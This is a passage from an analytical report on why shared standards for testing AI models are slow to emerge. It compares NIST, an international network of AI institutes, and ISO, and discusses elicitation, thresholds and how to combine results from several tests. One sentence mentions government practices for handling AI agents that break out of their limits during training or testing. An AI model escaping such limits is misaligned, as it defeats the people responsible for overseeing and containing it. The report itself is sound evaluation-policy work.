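If confusion over words slowed agreement, even bodies that work closely together would define the same term differently, and drafters would have to spend time resolving the differences. The Network and NIST do define "evaluation" differently, even though a NIST centre represents the United States in the Network. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model", which excludes interviewing engineers about the bug-fixing assistant. Such interviews would count under NIST's broader definition.

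It is less clear how much delay the inconsistent terminology causes. The Network dealt with it in a footnote, which explains that others call a set of tasks a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the whole exercise. NIST also points out that some inconsistencies are harmless. In machine learning, "test data" means data that developers kept out of training, which people can easily distinguish from testing as a way of evaluating a product.

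There are two better examples of words causing trouble. A year after proposing definitions for the four terms in TEVV, NIST was still asking how to define them. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" in two senses, and only legislators can change its wording.

### Models and systems

If the delay arose because the schools assess different things, agreement would come sooner on models, which most schools test, than on whole systems. The record so far fits this. The Network's guidance covers models, and its members left open several questions, including how to test systems.

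There is a simpler explanation, however. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance to the result. Suppose a model's score typically varies by 3 points between runs, the choice of harness adds variation of 5 points, and interaction with other agents adds 8. If these are independent, their squares add up:

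√(3² + 5² + 8²) ≈ 9.9

An evaluator would then need about 11 times as many measurements to get an average as precise as one for the model alone, even if all evaluators belonged to the same school.

The schools' differences probably add to the delay. Benchmark researchers want to hold the harness constant, while test engineers consider it part of the product. A committee that includes both has to write either two sets of rules or one vague set. Even "the model" can be ambiguous. The Network warns that companies hosting the same model may offer it with materially different capabilities, for example because they store its weights at lower precision or limit the length of its inputs.

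### Fixed conditions or best performance

The dispute over elicitation has the clearest history, and was already visible in the reading scores from the Network's 2024 pilot. It did not stop the members from publishing common guidance, in which the approach depends on each evaluator's objective. The guidance suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

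So the dispute weakened the agreement but shows little sign of having delayed it. The members also left open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, which matters to evaluators with small budgets. Accepting cheaper versions would be a bigger problem for dangerous-capability evaluators, who have to search for a model's best performance, than for evaluators who only need a ranking.

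### From a result to a decision

If the lack of a common decision rule were an obstacle, drafters would agree on how to run a test but not say what to do about the score. The Network did this when it left the interpretation of results out of its guidance. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) finds the same gap in benchmarks, which help people set minimum thresholds but rarely define what performance is adequate for a given policy.

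DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and NIST's centre, is an example. FedScoop reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. A benchmark researcher can rank the models from these results. A dangerous-capability evaluator would still need to know how much a novice gains from a model that, at best, is wrong a third of the time, and a test engineer would need a limit to test against.

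Merging the schools wouldn't supply that limit. Test engineers have a clear decision rule, but somebody has to give them the pass mark, and for a dangerous capability the pass mark depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Of the four mechanisms, this one leaves the largest gap in the published guidance, but the schools are least responsible for it.

### Other explanations

NIST says it doesn't prescribe methods because the field is changing too fast. That explains why its outline names no benchmarks, but not the trouble with vocabulary. The definitions of verification and validation come from ISO's quality standard and are much older than today's language models, so they would have been easy to agree on if speed of change were the whole problem.

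Many outside evaluators would put access and independence first. NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which they depend on the companies they assess. But evaluators still disagree about how to test open-weights models, which they can download and use as they like. The three institutes in the pilot disagreed in this way about Llama 3.1 405B.

Some governments also have good access to closed models. According to Edwards, the American centre's evaluations included unreleased models, and its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. A commentary from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, makes the general point in its title, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Better access would probably speed up work on dangerous capabilities, since few people get to practise on the newest models without safeguards, but evaluators would still have to decide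 which harness to use.

The Atlantic Council, another think tank, argues that AI governance has enough organisations but lacks ways for them to cooperate, and that governments, companies and researchers increasingly develop their own methodologies as a result. On this account, weak cooperation between institutions would cause both the divergence and the delay.

History gives this some support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's authority and resources with making the common task method the norm in AI research. DARPA paid the speech recognition teams, but nobody has similar power over today's leading developers, who get most of their money from investors and customers.

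Of the other explanations for the delay, conflicting interests are the hardest to separate from the differences between the schools. A rule about documenting prompts is a small burden for a company, while a common danger threshold could keep its product off the market. If interests were the obstacle, governments and companies would agree on planning and record-keeping but leave thresholds and disclosure open, and they have done so. Specialists from rival countries did agree on how to test military AI, but only in non-binding advice. Interests can also determine which method people prefer. A developer whose model does much better in its own harness has a commercial reason to argue for best elicitation, whatever school its staff belong to.

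### What counts as slow

Consensus standards take years in any field. ISO says to expect about three years from first proposal to publication. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the software testing standard that NIST used as a model for its outline, took longer. Work began in 2007, and the first three parts came out in 2013.

Schools of testing also disagreed over that standard. In 2014, testers who believed that good testing depends too much on context for a standard process petitioned ISO to withdraw it. ISO kept it and published further parts, so the disagreement didn't stop the standard, though some of the people it was meant for rejected it.

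Voluntary guidance can be much quicker. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices for handling AI agents that break out of their limits during training or testing. Three American agencies released them in October 2026, after a workshop in May.

| Document | Starting point | Status | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices for AI incidents | Workshop, May 2026 | Published, October 2026 | 5 months |
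| NIST's documentation standard | Project launch, March 2025 | Full draft, July 2026 | 16 months |
| NIST's TEVV standard | Project launch, March 2025 | Still an outline, July 2026 | 16 months so far |
| The Network's guidance | Network founded, November 2024 | Completed, July 2026 | 20 months |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, parts 1 to 3 | Project start, 2007 | Published, 2013 | 6 years |

A standard for AI assessment isn't late yet by ISO's usual pace. But the TEVV text hasn't entered ISO's process, which usually takes three years. If SC 42 accepted it in January 2027 and kept to that pace, the standard would appear in early 2030, a long wait for people who have to decide about models every few months.

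The two NIST drafts, one on documentation and one on TEVV, are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. They belong to the same pilot project and are to follow the same route to ISO. In September 2025 both were outlines. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) still included questions for reviewers about how detailed its templates should be and how to fit TEVV information into them. Ten months later, only the documentation standard had a full draft. Slow committees can't explain the difference, because neither text had reached a committee. Commercial interests don't explain it well either, since developers also have reasons to resist disclosure.

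Something about TEVV therefore seems to slow work on it. It could be the divergence between schools, the pace of change or the difficulty of testing AI. Alternatively, NIST may have put more people on documentation, and comparing two documents can't rule that out.

### Overlap or ease

If the schools' differences are delaying common standards, agreement should come first where their methods overlap, most obviously on automated capability tests. Benchmark researchers rely on these tests, psychometricians analyse the same item results, dangerous-capability evaluators use question sets like DualChem, and test engineers count testing as one method of evaluation. As expected, NIST's draft AI 800-2 and the Network's first guidance both cover automated tests.

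Automated tests are also the easiest kind to run, so the simpler explanation that people settle easy matters first fits equally well. The drafters' own reasons favour it. Both the Network and NIST's centre give practical reasons for starting with automated tests, and neither says it chose them because different schools share them.

Separating the two accounts requires looking at methods that are easy but used by only one school, or hard but used by several.

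| | Several schools use it | Mostly one school uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Automated capability tests: both accounts predict early agreement | Acceptance tests with a fixed number of trials: early if ease matters, late if overlap does |
| Hard | Tests of agents: late if ease matters, early if overlap does | Trials with novices in a laboratory: both accounts predict late agreement |

The evidence on agents is mixed. AI 800-2 covers agents to some extent, but the Network postponed the topic, and its members were still discussing open questions about agents in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI. Acceptance tests look like a good future test case. The arithmetic behind 299 trials without a failure is old and simple, so if ease is what matters, committees should adopt it easily for AI systems with a narrow use.

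Neither account predicts that NIST would release draft guidance on measuring uplift in November 2026, only ten months after its draft on benchmarks, since uplift studies are difficult and few evaluators run them. Demand from national security officials may have mattered more than overlap or ease. The guidance is also only a draft from one agency, which is far short of an agreement between several.

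Delegates to ISO committees submit written comments on each draft, and these would be better evidence. A researcher with access to them could count how many concern definitions, the object of the test, elicitation or thresholds, and measure how long each took to resolve. If comments about national or commercial advantage took up most of the time, differences between the schools would explain less of the delay than they seem to.

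An experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could ask small groups to write a two-page protocol for testing the same model, with some groups drawn from one school and others from all four. If the mixed groups took much longer or left more decisions to the reader, divergence would be at least one cause of the delay.

### The case for several methods

Even if divergence slows agreement, getting rid of it might be a mistake, because different decisions need different evidence. Schwartz and colleagues set out which questions each approach can answer. A benchmark can show how often a system gives an accurate answer, while verification and validation can show whether it does what the vendor claims. To find out whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work, evaluators have to study people at work. Burden and colleagues add that the maker of a self-driving car needs strong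 guarantees, but someone who wants to sort pictures of pets can reasonably rely on a benchmark.

NIST takes this position in its TEVV-Athlon framework, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

Relying on a single method also distorts what people build. Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmarking had turned AI research into an "epistemic monoculture", a field with only one accepted way of showing that an idea is good. Eriksson and colleagues report that Koch and Peterson noticed several established approaches, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, fading quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks, because deep learning models reliably score higher when developers add data and computing power, which suits them to competing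 for the top score. When only a record score earns a prestigious publication, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

Deep learning might also have won because it worked better, and Koch and Peterson don't claim that benchmarks were the only cause. Their history is about what researchers build, not about how regulators should assess it. But the incentive would be similar. If one test decided whether a company could release a model, the company would train its models for that test.

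It might also reward luck. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning researchers should judge work by its ideas, cites studies in which the choice of test set often affected the ranking more than the methods did, and random variation between training runs could exceed the reported gains.

Using several tests makes this kind of optimisation harder if the tests really differ, but a developer can train for ten public question sets almost as easily as for one. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. His company makes such tests, so he has an interest in saying this, but the evidence of contamination in public benchmarks supports his claim.

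### Rules for combining evidence

The reply to this argument is that several methods help a decision-maker only if their results can be combined. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter, asks developers to admit several groups of evaluators and encourage them to report where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. Readers can interpret these differences only if the evaluators use terms the same way, or at least define them. The Atlantic Council compares the arrangement it wants to the internet, which has no central authority but works because independent networks follow shared technical standards.

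Agreeing on common terms doesn't settle what to do when results conflict. Suppose three independent tests each detect 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. How well they protect the public depends heavily on how many must flag a model before anyone acts.

| Act if an alarm comes from | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test | 99% | 14% |
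| At least two tests | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three tests | 51% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three tests to raise an alarm makes the combination much worse at catching dangerous models than any one test alone. A company could follow that rule and truthfully say it had used three different methods.

Real tests are rarely independent. If all three teams get four days with a model and none finds a good harness, they will probably all miss the same capability, and three clean results will provide little more evidence than one. Nobody knows the tests' error rates, because estimating them would require many models already known to be dangerous or harmless. Evaluators can reduce both problems by publishing results for each item and repeating one another's tests. Which row of the table to use depends on whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to hold back a harmless one, which is a question for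 governments and the public.
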